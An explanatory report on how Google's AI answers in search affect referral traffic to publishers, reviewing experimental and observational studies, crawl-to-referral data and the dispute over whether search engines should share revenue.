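# AI Answers in Search Results: Their Effect on Traffic to Publishers and the Case For and Against Sharing Revenue

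## How search engines send visitors to websites, and what AI answers change

An AI answer is a search engine's response to a query, written by a language model (a program trained to produce text) and usually shown with links to sources. Google has about 90% of the global search market, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), so most of the debate concerns its two products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews appear on the ordinary results page, and Google made them standard for users in the United States in May 2024. AI Mode is a separate conversational page where the answer replaces the list of links. In June 2026, Google reported in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over one billion.

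The material for these answers comes from publishers, which in this debate means anyone who puts content on a website, including newspapers, encyclopedias, shops, universities and gardening bloggers. Search engines have copied publishers' pages without payment since the 1990s, and most publishers welcomed this because the engines sent them readers. Publishers and Google now disagree about whether that exchange is still fair.

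### From a query to a visit

Google's guidance for website owners uses the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Before anyone types it, a crawler (a program that fetches web pages) has followed links to a gardening site and copied its pages. Google analyses the copies and stores the results in an index, a large database of what each page contains. When someone enters the query, ranking software selects pages from the index and orders them by likely usefulness. The results page shows each one as a title, a link and a snippet, a short extract from the page or a description of it. Advertisers pay for some of the links. The others are called organic links, and clicks on them are organic clicks. The resulting visits are part of the gardening site's referral traffic, the visits that reach it through links on other services.

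Three measures describe what happens on the results page. An impression is one display of a site's link to a user. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, so a page with 1,000 impressions and 30 clicks has a rate of 3%. A zero-click search is one that ends without the user visiting an outside website. Such searches are common even without AI. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded the browsing of American volunteers and found that half of the searches with no AI Overview led to no organic click. These searches still averaged 0.63 organic clicks each, because some people opened several results. A change in the zero-click rate therefore does not translate directly into a change in clicks per search.

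A site can earn money from a visit in several ways. Advertisers pay the gardening site to show ads beside the article. If the article recommends a weedkiller through an affiliate link, the shop pays the site a commission on each sale. A newspaper hopes that some visitors from Google will eventually subscribe. Wikipedia carries no advertising and asks its readers for donations; according to industry estimates cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 70–80% of its traffic comes from organic search. Advertising is the easiest of these revenue sources to observe from outside. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the AI Overview-cited pages they checked.

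### Inside an AI Overview

Google does not show an AI Overview for every query. It says it shows one when the answer adds something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in the answer's quality. It withholds answers on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics. Google does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders can only submit queries and record the results. Xu and colleagues did this with 55,393 queries that were trending in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026.

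AI Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries that began with a question word and 9.5% of all other queries. Among the questions, the rate was 84.3% for "how" and 47.9% for "who". Longer queries also got more AI Overviews, even when they were not questions. By subject, the rate ranged from 46.1% for hobbies and leisure down to 7.5% for politics and 3.5% for beauty and fashion. Health is surely a sensitive topic, but its rate was 26.6%, so Google does not apply its caution evenly. The question about the weedy lawn is a long "how" query about a hobby, and all three traits were associated with more AI answers.

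Once the system has chosen to answer a query, it breaks the query into related searches and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about weeds in a lawn, Google's examples are searches for the best weedkillers, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to keep them from coming back. The ordinary ranking systems retrieve pages from the index for these searches. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes a single text using material from those pages. Basing a model's answer on pages retrieved at the time it answers is called grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation. Only pages that are in the index and eligible to appear with a snippet can be sources, so the crawling that a publisher permits for ordinary search also supplies the AI answer.

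Grounding does not guarantee that the answer matches its sources. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they collected into 98,020 factual claims, compared each with the cited pages, and found 11.0% unsupported. The cited pages did not address most of the unsupported claims. In fewer cases, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed with one another.

Links to sources appear within the text of the answer or beside it. Xu and colleagues counted a median of eight per AI Overview, but users may not see them all. When Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) collected results pages for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* in April 2025, the desktop layout highlighted at most three sources until the user asked for more, and a phone might show none until the user expanded the answer. Google says it has since added more links inside the text and previews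 of the linked sites.

AI answers often cite sites that don't rank well. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited by AI Overviews were absent from the first page of results for the same query. A site can gain a link this way, and a top-ranked site can go unmentioned. Researchers disagree about whether smaller sites benefit overall. Xu and colleagues found citations less concentrated than ordinary results, with the five most frequent hosts taking 20.0% of citations and 47.0% of first-page links. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ranked sites by traffic and found that AI answers linked to the thousand most visited sites more often than ordinary search did, and to obscure sites less often. Both findings could be true, since citations can be spread over many hosts that are all fairly large, but the papers also sampled different queries, and neither settles whether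 smaller sites benefit.

Position on the page also matters. In Agarwal and Sen's data, more than 80% of AI Overviews appeared above every organic result. In that position, the answer to the lawn question puts a few paragraphs on herbicides and mowing height above the gardening site's link, even if the site ranks first. Google still shows advertisements on the page, sometimes above the AI Overview.

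### AI Mode

AI Mode has its own tab in Google Search, next to the image and shopping tabs. It uses the same fan-out, splitting one query into many searches, and returns one written response with supporting links (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). The user can then ask a follow-up, such as "what about clover?", and get another response in the same conversation.

The main difference for publishers is that users can still scroll to the ranked list under an AI Overview, while AI Mode has no such list, so a visit depends almost entirely on a link within the response. AI Mode is still the smaller channel. It accounted for 6.8% of the searches that the analytics company Similarweb tracked in October 2026, according to *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). The number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January.

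### Grounding and training

A publisher's page can contribute to an AI answer through grounding or through training. Training, which includes later fine-tuning, uses a body of text to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) before the user types anything. A model trained on thousands of gardening pages can write about weeds without fetching any of them, and there is usually no practical way to trace a sentence back to one page. Grounding uses particular pages when the answer is produced. Google can link to those pages and record which ones it used, so a payment per use is at least conceivable.

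Google's controls follow the same division. Google's *Search generative AI control*, a help page for website owners, describes a setting that removes a site's links from AI answers in Search and stops Google from grounding those answers in the site's content. The setting does not affect training, for which Google refers owners to a separate control called Google-Extended. Google told the UK Parliament in evidence that Google-Extended also keeps a site's data out of some grounding outside Search, namely for Gemini Apps and for Vertex AI, a service for software developers. A publisher can therefore opt out of either training or AI answers in Search without opting out of the other. A law or licence that covers only training would not affect the supply of pages to AI Overviews.

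### What determines the number of visits

Agarwal and Sen break the traffic that Google sends to other sites into two factors:

**visits from search = number of searches × organic clicks per search**

The second factor is an average over searches that get an AI answer and searches that do not:

**organic clicks per search = (share answered × clicks per answered search) + (share unanswered × clicks per unanswered search)**

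AI answers can change how many visits websites get by changing how many clicks each search produces or how many searches people make. The total effect also depends on the share of searches that show an AI answer.

The number of visits websites get from search depends on how many searches people make, how many of those get an AI answer, and how often people click in each case. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that people make 1,000 searches and that each yields 0.6 organic clicks on average, which gives 600 visits. Google then begins to answer 400 of the searches, and clicks on those fall to 0.4 each. The total becomes 160 + 360 = 520 visits, a loss of 13%, although clicks on the affected searches fell by a third. If Google extends its answers to 800 searches and click rates stay the same, visits drop to 440. If it answers 40% of searches, people would have to make about 1,154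 searches, some 15% more, to bring visits back to 600.

The example assumes that searches with an AI answer would otherwise have earned as many clicks as other searches. This may not be true, because most AI answers appear on searches that ask a question, and people may click differently after those searches. The loss from an AI answer is the difference between the clicks a search would have received without it and the clicks it did receive. Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews from a random group of users and estimated that the overviews reduced clicks on these searches by 38%.

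Sources disagree about whether AI answers change the number of searches. Google says that people search more often because of its AI features. Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews from some users and found no difference in search frequency between them and users who saw the overviews. But they observed participants for only two weeks, too short a time to rule out a slow change of habit. Search counts are also hard to compare over time, because Search Console, Google's reporting tool for site owners, logs each follow-up question in AI Mode as a new query, according to GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console*. A conversation of five turns therefore counts as five searches, where one search and some reading might have been enough before. The number of searches can then rise and clicks per search fall without any change in the number of visits.

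The same arithmetic applies to a single site, whose clicks equal its impressions multiplied by its click-through rate. A citation in an AI answer adds an impression. If few people click on it, the site's click-through rate falls even when the site has lost no visits, so a falling rate is weak evidence of harm unless clicks fall too. Until recently, site owners could not separate these effects. Search Console began to show clicks and click-through rates for AI Overviews and AI Mode at the start of December 2026, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*.

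### How often AI Overviews appear

Published estimates of the share of Google searches that show an AI Overview range from about one in seven to nearly all. The highest estimate comes from *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), which compares Google with Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine.

| Study | Searches examined | Period | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
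| Chapekis and colleagues | Google searches by a panel of 900 US adults | March 2025 | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | A fixed set of queries, US results | 2025 | 67% |
| Agarwal and Sen | 70,132 searches by US desktop users | January–February 2026 | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending US queries | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | Collected English-language queries | Published September 2026 | 97.0% |

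Most of the spread comes from the choice of queries. More than half of the trending queries that Xu and colleagues issued were about sport, and under 8% were questions. If half had been questions and the rate for each type had stayed the same, AI answers would have appeared on about 37% of queries instead of 13.7%. Aral and colleagues drew their queries from nine collections of real searches, including one of questions put to Google and one of searches about Covid. Such collections are good for comparing one year with another, but they don't reflect the mix of searches a person makes in an ordinary week. That mix includes many navigational searches, such as typing a bank's name to reach its site. Aral and colleagues found AI answers on 12% of navigational searches worldwide, compared with 60% of questions. Agarwal and Sen say this difference in mix probably explains why their own figure is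 lower.

The best of these estimates for the share of real users' searches that came with an AI answer in early 2026 is 42%, because it is based on queries that people typed for their own purposes. However, the participants were Americans who had signed up to a platform for paid research studies and who used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the estimate excludes searches on phones. The 18% that Chapekis and colleagues measured has a similar basis but is almost a year older, and Google expanded AI Overviews considerably in the meantime.

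The clearest evidence of that expansion comes from Aral and colleagues, who ran identical queries in 2024 and 2025. The share of US queries that returned AI answers rose from 42% to 67% (the 42% matches Agarwal and Sen's figure only by coincidence). Because the queries were the same, the increase must come from Google's decisions or technology, not from a change in what people ask. AI answers appeared on 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025.

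## The argument that search and publishers benefit each other

Search engines have long defended their free use of web pages by pointing out that publishers gain from it too. The argument runs as follows:

1. A search engine needs publishers' pages, because it would otherwise have nothing to index.
2. A publisher needs people to find its pages, and search engines bring many of them.
3. Each side gains more from the exchange than it gives up.
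4. Therefore neither side owes the other any payment.

The fact that search engines and publishers both benefit does not by itself show that search engines should pay nothing, because it leaves open how the two sides should divide the gain. A landlord and a tenant both gain from a lease, and the tenant still pays rent. Defenders of free use therefore need another premise, usually that publishers accept the terms freely and could withdraw if they disliked them.

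### How Google and publishers describe the exchange

Google made this argument while Australia's competition regulator was considering whether platforms should pay for news. Google's *A fact-based discussion about news online* (2020) describes "a substantial two-way value exchange". It says that Google Search sent Australian news publishers 3.44 billion free visits in 2018 and cites the consultancy Deloitte's estimate that a visit is worth about AU$0.063. At that rate, the visits were worth roughly AU$217 million. Elsewhere, Google compares itself to a newsstand. Print publishers pay newsstands to display their papers, while Google displays their articles at no cost, so on this view any payment would more naturally go from publishers to Google.

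Google says that Search and Google News send publishers 24 billion clicks a month worldwide, each worth between US$0.06 and US$0.08, for a total of $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion a month. These totals overstate what publishers gain, because some of those readers would have arrived anyway, for example by typing in a newspaper's address.

Google has kept to this position since it introduced AI answers. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, its head of Search wrote that "Search's value exchange with the web remains strong" (Reid, 2025).

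Publishers disputed the terms well before AI answers existed. In a white paper, the News Media Alliance (2020), a trade body for American publishers, called Google a "frenemy" and asked Congress to explore ways to ensure that publishers are compensated. The newer objection is that Google has changed the exchange itself. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Billboard, sued Google in September 2025. According to Outlook Business, Penske says it had long let Google crawl its sites under a "fundamental bargain". PPC Land reported that the complaint describes this permission as having the "limited purpose of generating search referral traffic". A later filing, quoted by Search Engine Journal, accuses Google of having "shattered the longstanding bargain". It also gives Google's reply that no reciprocal agreement exists because Google never "promised to deliver" any search traffic.

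Google can claim without contradiction that the exchange benefits both sides and that it never promised anything. But without a promise, a publisher that dislikes the new terms cannot hold Google to the old ones. Unless the law gives the publisher some other claim, it can only accept the new terms or leave.

### Evidence from news aggregators

Publishers had a similar dispute with Google over news aggregators such as Google News, which collect headlines and short extracts from many outlets and link to the full articles. Publishers feared that people would read the extracts instead of the articles, which economists call a substitution effect. Google replied that the links led people to articles they would not otherwise have found, which is called a market-expansion effect. Both effects can occur at once, so researchers looked for occasions when an aggregator, or some of its content, suddenly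 disappeared.

The clearest case is Spain, where a new law required aggregators to pay publishers for links and extracts, and publishers could not waive the fee. Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News on 16 December 2014, shortly before the law took effect. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) compared Spanish news sites with foreign ones before and after the closure. Daily visits to the Spanish sites fell by 8% to 14%, and the loss was larger at sites with fewer visits. The paper also found some evidence that advertising revenue fell.

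In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021) used individual browsing records to study the same event. They paired 2,317 people who had used Google News with 2,317 similar people who had not. Unusually, they matched people by their behaviour after the closure. Once Google News was gone, both groups had the same ways of finding news, so two people who then read alike probably had the same tastes. Any difference between them before the closure could therefore be attributed to Google News, assuming that using it had not permanently changed anyone's habits.

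While Google News was available, its users viewed about 10% more pages on publishers' sites than matched non-users did. They read 29% more articles but viewed publishers' home pages 8.5% less often, because Google News took them straight to the articles. Outlets outside the top 20 gained 26% in page views, while the top 20 gained nothing overall because their extra article views only made up for lost home-page views. Athey and colleagues note that home pages bring in a large share of advertising revenue, so the biggest newspapers may have lost money. Those newspapers had also been the main advocates of the Spanish law.

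The two Spanish studies' estimates are less consistent than they look, because the 10% applies only to people who used Google News, while the 8% to 14% applies to all visits to the sites. If Google News users had accounted for a third of page views, for example, a 10% loss among them would have cut the total by only about 3%. Other aggregators closed around the same time, which may explain some of the gap. The studies also differ on whether Google News replaced direct visits to publishers' sites. In Calzada and Gil's 2016 draft, direct visits to Spanish sites fell after the closure, which suggested that Google News had been making people more aware of those sites. Athey and colleagues found that people went directly to publishers' sites less often while they had Google News. Their evidence is better on this point because it tracks individual readers. It shows that Google News did replace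 some direct visits, but that the extra article views outweighed this loss.

The third study, *Content Aggregation by Platforms* (Chiou and Tucker, 2015), examines a contract dispute during which Google News stopped carrying stories from the Associated Press, an American news agency, for about seven weeks from late December 2009. Yahoo! News kept the stories, so its users served as the comparison group. The odds that a user visited a news site immediately after Google News fell by 28% relative to Yahoo! News, although this result was significant only at the 10% level, a loose statistical standard. The drop was larger for sites that featured more Associated Press stories. Visits to Google News itself did not fall.

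This case resembles an AI answer more than the Spanish case does, because Google had been showing much of each story's text on its own pages. People still clicked through to news sites, often to local papers with fuller coverage of the same events. But Google had a licence to show those stories, so the result does not support the claim that mutual benefit makes a licence unnecessary. Calzada and Gil did not draw that conclusion from the Spanish case either. They say in a summary by the Smith School of Business that their results favour letting publishers and aggregators "negotiate their own specific terms".

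### Why aggregators increased visits

Athey and colleagues give a definition that makes the condition for mutual benefit exact. Suppose a reader gets through P articles an hour on publishers' sites when no aggregator exists. Once there is an aggregator, the reader reaches D articles by the old routes, such as searching or typing an address, and A articles through the aggregator's links. The aggregator is a complement to publishers if

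**D + A ≥ P**

and a substitute if the sum is smaller than P. The reader also learns something from the headlines and extracts on the aggregator's own page. Call this amount H, measured in articles. It benefits the reader but brings the publishers no visits.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that P is 10 and an aggregator makes D 7, A 4 and H 2. Publishers now get 11 article views an hour instead of 10, and the reader gets the equivalent of 13 articles. A service that answers questions fully on its own page might leave D at 7, reduce A to 1 and raise H to 7. The reader would be better off still, with the equivalent of 15 articles, but publishers would get only 8 views. People can therefore like and use a service more while publishers lose from it.

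Google News kept H fairly small because an extract of a sentence or two rarely replaces a story. It increased A by saving people the work of finding articles. After Google News closed in Spain, its former users read less breaking news, less hard news and fewer stories that their favourite outlets covered poorly. These are the hardest kinds of news to find by visiting a few familiar home pages. Small outlets gained most from Google News because readers cannot go directly to a site they do not know exists.

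When small outlets do original reporting, an aggregator that sends them readers helps pay for it, but when they mostly rewrite other papers' stories, it helps them take readers from the papers that did the work. Athey and colleagues could not tell which was more common. *Competing for Attention on Information Platforms*, a CESifo working paper, argues that small firms benefit mostly on platforms that match buyers with products, while news outlets on a platform compete for attention. The Spanish results do show a benefit to small outlets, but only for one aggregator in 2014.

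### What an AI answer changes

The argument for mutual benefit holds only if people still want to read the page after seeing the search engine's extract, they follow the links, and publishers can withdraw if the terms are bad. AI answers make all three conditions harder to meet.

An AI answer is more likely than an extract to satisfy the reader completely. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan say that findings about aggregators therefore cannot simply be applied to AI Overviews, because an aggregator mostly directs people to pages that meet their needs, while an AI answer can meet the need itself. For example, a headline about a new herbicide gives people a reason to read the article, but a list of steps for killing weeds may be all they wanted. Reid accepts that people who ask when the next full moon is may not click any further, and says the same was true of older features such as sports scores.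 AI answers extend the problem to questions that used to require reading a page, though Reid maintains that people still click when they want more depth or want to buy something.

Publishers also get few visits from AI answers that use and cite their work. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, citations inside AI Overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks.

Publishers' ability to leave was doubtful even before AI. In October 2014, Google asked German publishers to let it show extracts from their articles in Google News without payment, and more than 200 refused. Google then shortened their extracts, and the publishers soon gave in. Calzada and Gil found no significant loss of visits across all the publishers that refused, but an 8% loss at the outlets of Axel Springer, the large publisher that had led the resistance. In Belgium, newspapers won a court ruling against Google News and then asked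 to be linked again.

These reversals show that a publisher does better with a full listing than without one while its rivals are still listed, but not that publishers as a group would refuse payment if they could all hold out together. Leaving Google Search would hurt a publisher far more than leaving Google News because of Google's share of the search market, and Penske's complaint depends on that harm. Claims Journal's *Rolling Stone, Billboard Owner Penske Sues Google Over AI Overviews* (2025) reports Penske's claim that Google lists publishers in its search results only if it can also use their articles in AI summaries, and that it would otherwise have to pay for the articles.

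Google has since let publishers opt out of AI answers while staying in ordinary search results. This does not restore the old exchange of content for traffic, because Google can still write an answer from other sites' pages and place it above the publisher's link. Agarwal and Sen expect a publisher to get little traffic from such a search whether or not it opts out.

Some of the benefits survive, because AI answers often cite low-ranked sites and so can still introduce people to sites they did not know. Reddit, a large discussion site, may be an example. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and others (2026), which found that the numbers of comments and commenters on Reddit rose after its communities were exposed to AI Overviews. Reddit does not usually rank near the top of ordinary results, but AI Overviews cite it often, so it gained visibility much as small Spanish outlets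 did from Google News. However, Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google, which makes it a poor example of a free exchange. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that search traffic fell for Wikipedia, which already ranked near the top for many searches and had less visibility to gain.

Another claimed benefit is that easier searching may lead people to search more and visit more sites. Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed no rise in searches, and participants did not report that search was better or that information was easier to find when AI Overviews were present. A survey could miss a small improvement, but these results do not support the idea that extra searches make up for the lost clicks.

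### Crawl-to-referral ratios

Publishers who think the exchange has become unfair often point to the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch from websites for each visitor the company sends back. The best-known figures come from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about 20% of the world's websites, according to Dataconomy (2025). Cloudflare sells publishers tools for managing crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

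Belson and Rhea explain in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* how Cloudflare calculates the ratio. Cloudflare divides the number of web pages that a company's crawlers request, excluding images and other files, by the number of page requests that carry a "Referer" header naming that company. Browsers often send this header to tell a website which site the visitor came from.

The table gives the number of pages fetched per counted visitor in 2026, based on Cloudflare data compiled in SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026).

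| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic (maker of Claude) | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity (an AI search service) | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Mistral (a French AI company) | 22 | 29,943 | No visitors counted |

Other companies with search engines had October ratios of 15 (Yandex), 39 (Microsoft) and 55 (Baidu). Search engines send back far more visitors per page fetched than AI companies do. In *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights*, written for Cloudflare, Lee and Payne call the AI companies' ratios "fundamentally unfair". But the ratio is a poor measure of what either side gains.

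One problem with the ratio is that it misses many visitors. Belson and Rhea say that visits from Claude's app carry no Referer header, and they believe the same is true of other companies' apps, so the published ratios may be too high by an unknown amount. Anthropic told Dataconomy in 2025 that it could not confirm Cloudflare's figures and that its referrals were growing rapidly. OpenAI's ratio in October 2026 shows how large the error can be. It rose from 361 to 1,995 in Cloudflare's data, while visits from ChatGPT to SEOmator's own site increased by 48% from September to October. SEOmator could recognise these visits by a tag in the links even when the header was missing, and the share with a header fell from about half to almost none. These visits were to only one site, so they cannot show what happened everywhere.

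The number of pages fetched is just as hard to interpret. Cloudflare combines all of a company's crawlers, including those that collect text for training and cannot send anyone back to the sites they crawl. *The crawl-to-click gap* (Cloudflare, 2025) estimated that about 80% of AI crawling over the preceding year was for training. Cloudflare also found, according to PPC Land, that more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate is of pages that have not changed since the last visit. And a company can fetch a page once and use it in many answers, but this counts as only one fetch in the ratio.

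The ratio can also stay the same while a publisher loses readers. If Google fetches 4,000 pages from a site in a month and sends it 1,000 visitors, the ratio is 4:1. If Google then fetches half as many pages and sends half as many visitors, the ratio is still 4:1, but the site has lost 500 visitors. Something like this may be happening on a larger scale. In Cloudflare's data, Google's ratio was 3.8 in January 2025, before AI Overviews spread to many more searches. It reached 22.5 that April and was back at 3.8 in October 2026. The ratio alone would suggest that Google's exchange with publishers is the same as it was before that spread.

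Such ratios can rise just because a crawler fetches more pages, which does not make visitors any harder to attract. Cloudflare itself read too much into them when it wrote that getting traffic from OpenAI is 750 times more difficult than it was from "the Google of old". That figure is OpenAI's ratio at the time, about 1,500, divided by the 2:1 that Cloudflare's chief executive gives for Google a decade earlier.

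The ratio also doesn't show what a visit is worth, or whether a publisher gains from appearing in AI answers that nobody clicks. PPC Land describes research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The researchers attributed most of the loss to people seeing the publishers' names less often in AI answers, and a smaller part to lost clicks from those answers. An earlier version of the study put the loss at 23% of monthly visits for large publishers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the researchers' explanation is right, some publishers benefit from AI crawlers in a way that referral counts don't measure.

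## How much an AI answer reduces clicks on a search page

Researchers outside Google can test the effect of AI Overviews by changing what the browser displays. Agarwal and Sen built a Chrome extension that removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group of users. Their field experiment is better evidence than the observational studies described later in this section, because those compare searches that may differ in more than whether an AI Overview appeared.

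### The field experiment

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension also checked their browsing history and admitted only people who had been active on at least 10 of the past 20 days, visited Google at least 10 times and opened at least 25 different sites. These checks excluded people who used their computers mainly to answer paid surveys. According to PPC Land, which covered a June 2026 revision of the paper, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 entered the experiment.

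The study randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group of 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the search results up to close the gap. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode whenever they searched. The extension recorded everyone's searches and clicks for about two weeks. Afterwards, over 95% of people in the control group and the group without AI Overviews said they had noticed no change or were not sure, so few can have behaved differently because they knew something was missing.

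Those two groups made 70,132 searches. The extension also logged each time Google tried to show an AI Overview to someone who would not see it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare both groups on searches where an AI Overview was due. The other searches served as a placebo test, since the extension changed nothing on those pages and the groups should have behaved alike.

| Average per search | AI Overview due and shown | AI Overview due but hidden | None due, control group | None due, group without AI Overviews |
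|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no organic click | 72% | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Clicks on Google's own features | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Clicks on advertisements | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

When an AI Overview appeared, it cut organic clicks by 38%, from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, and raised the share of searches with no organic click by a third. Organic clicks include clicks on links inside the AI Overview, so the 38% fall is net of the visits those links bring. The placebo searches showed no statistically significant difference. In the June revision, which covers 68,089 searches, Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8%. Google's main reply is that AI Overviews mostly remove visits of little value.

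Clicks on ads did not change, which suggests that the loss falls on publishers, not Google's advertisers. But people clicked an ad in only about one in fifty of the searches that would normally show an AI Overview, and Agarwal and Sen say their data could miss a small effect.

After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the treatments, removing AI Overviews for the people who had seen them and restoring them for the others. About 60% of participants still had the extension installed, Sen told podcast host Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. Clicks per search rose among the people who lost AI Overviews and fell among those who regained them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. These changes make it unlikely that a chance difference between the groups caused the original result.

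### From answered searches to all searches

The 38% is often misread as a fall in all the clicks that publishers get from Google. The headline of Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, for example, reads "AI Overviews Cut Clicks 40%" without limiting the figure to searches that show one. Most searches in the experiment did not. Weighting both kinds of search by their shares in each group gives the average for all searches:

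**AI Overviews shown: (0.43 × 0.38) + (0.57 × 0.63) = 0.52 clicks per search**

**AI Overviews hidden: (0.41 × 0.61) + (0.59 × 0.66) = 0.64 clicks per search**

The fall from 0.64 to 0.52 is about 19%, half the headline figure.

Even 19% may be slightly too high. The group without AI Overviews also clicked slightly more on the placebo searches (0.66 times versus 0.63), and hiding AI Overviews probably didn't cause that. If both groups had made 0.63 clicks on those searches and the share with an AI Overview had been 42% in each, the fall would be about 16%.

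Agarwal and Sen also added up each person's clicks over the fortnight for the 713 people in the two groups who stayed active throughout. Those who saw AI Overviews made an average of 98.1 searches and 51.4 organic clicks. Those who did not made 93.0 searches and 60.1 organic clicks. By this measure, AI Overviews reduced total organic clicks by about 15%.

The difference between 15% and 19% comes from the number of searches. Clicks per search fell by 19% among these people too, but those who saw AI Overviews made five more searches each, which made up for some of the lost visits. The standard error was 8.6 searches, so the five extra searches could easily be due to chance differences between the groups rather than an effect of AI Overviews.

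The finding that AI Overviews do not change how often people search is uncertain for the same reason. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 fewer searches per person to about 22 more. A gain of 22 would be just enough to make up for the lower click rate. Nothing in the experiment suggests that so large a gain is likely, but a modest one is possible. A fair estimate is that AI Overviews reduce publishers' organic clicks from these Google users by 15% to 19%.

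If AI Overviews spread to 60% of searches and had the same effect on each, clicks would fall by about 22%. But the effect might be smaller on searches that don't yet show an AI Overview, because it varies with what people search for.

### Which searches and links lose clicks

The June revision divides searches by purpose. PPC Land reports that 71% were informational (looking to find something out), 18% navigational (looking for a particular site) and 12% transactional (looking to buy or do something). Hiding AI Overviews added 0.26 clicks to the average informational search and had no clear effect on the other two types, although those samples were small. Search Engine Journal reports that an AI Overview would normally have appeared for 53% of informational searches, 15% of navigational ones and 6% of transactional ones, which means that about nine in ten AI Overviews appeared on informational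 searches. A site that explains how to get rid of weeds is therefore much more exposed to lost clicks than one that sells weedkiller.

The effect also depended on the AI Overview's position on the page. When it was at the top, people averaged 0.60 organic clicks without it and 0.32 with it, a fall of 47%. (Agarwal and Sen describe the same gap as an 88% increase when the AI Overview is hidden.) When it was lower down, it made practically no difference: 0.69 clicks without it and 0.68 with it.

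Google might be able to restore the lost visits by moving its answers down the page, but the experiment did not test this. Google chose the position, and it may put AI Overviews lower on searches where people want to visit a site anyway. Click rates on those searches were high with or without the AI Overview, which fits that explanation. Agarwal and Sen say that testing the effect of position would require varying it at random.

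The first organic result lost the most clicks. With an AI Overview at the top of the page, it received 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. The second result received 0.04 instead of 0.09, and the third 0.02 instead of 0.05. All three lost about half their clicks or slightly more.

### How far the results apply

The participants were not a cross-section of Google users. The experiment left out phones, where an AI Overview can fill most of the screen. The participants may also have clicked more than most people do. In the control group, 60% of searches led to no organic click. The figure for all US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 was as high as 68%, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro cited in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

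Participants averaged about 38 years old, younger than the typical American adult. Hiding AI Overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search among people over 37 and 0.18 among those 37 or younger, so an older sample might have shown a larger loss. On the other hand, it added 0.28 clicks among people comfortable with AI tools and 0.15 among those less comfortable. People who earn money from online studies are probably more comfortable with such tools than the general public, which would make the experiment's estimate too high. These two biases work in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. The sample was also smaller than the roughly 1,500 people planned in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the experiment's public registration. The main result is clear despite the shortfall, but differences between subgroups are much less certain.

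Novelty is unlikely to explain the result, since AI Overviews had been standard for about 20 months. But habits could change over a period longer than two weeks. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past AI Overviews, which would reduce the loss, or switch to AI Mode, which would increase it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cover a longer period with observational data from Wikipedia and also find a loss of search traffic.

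The 38% loss of clicks is the effect of today's AI Overviews compared with nothing in their place, because the extension cut the Overview out of a page that Google had designed to include one. The loss compared with the Google of 2023 could be smaller. Before AI Overviews existed, Google already answered some queries with a featured snippet, an extract from one site at the top of the page. If Google would have shown a snippet where it now shows an AI Overview, some of those clicks would have been lost anyway.

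In the survey at the end of the two weeks, both groups gave Google nearly identical scores, around four out of five, for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. This finding has been used to argue that AI Overviews are useless, and Radsch's headline includes the claim that they "Give Users Nothing". People in the AI Mode group gave much lower scores, so the survey could detect a strong reaction. But Agarwal told Seufert that each AI Overview might have been slightly convenient in a way nobody remembered two weeks later. The survey also did not measure how much time people saved or whether they got the right answer.

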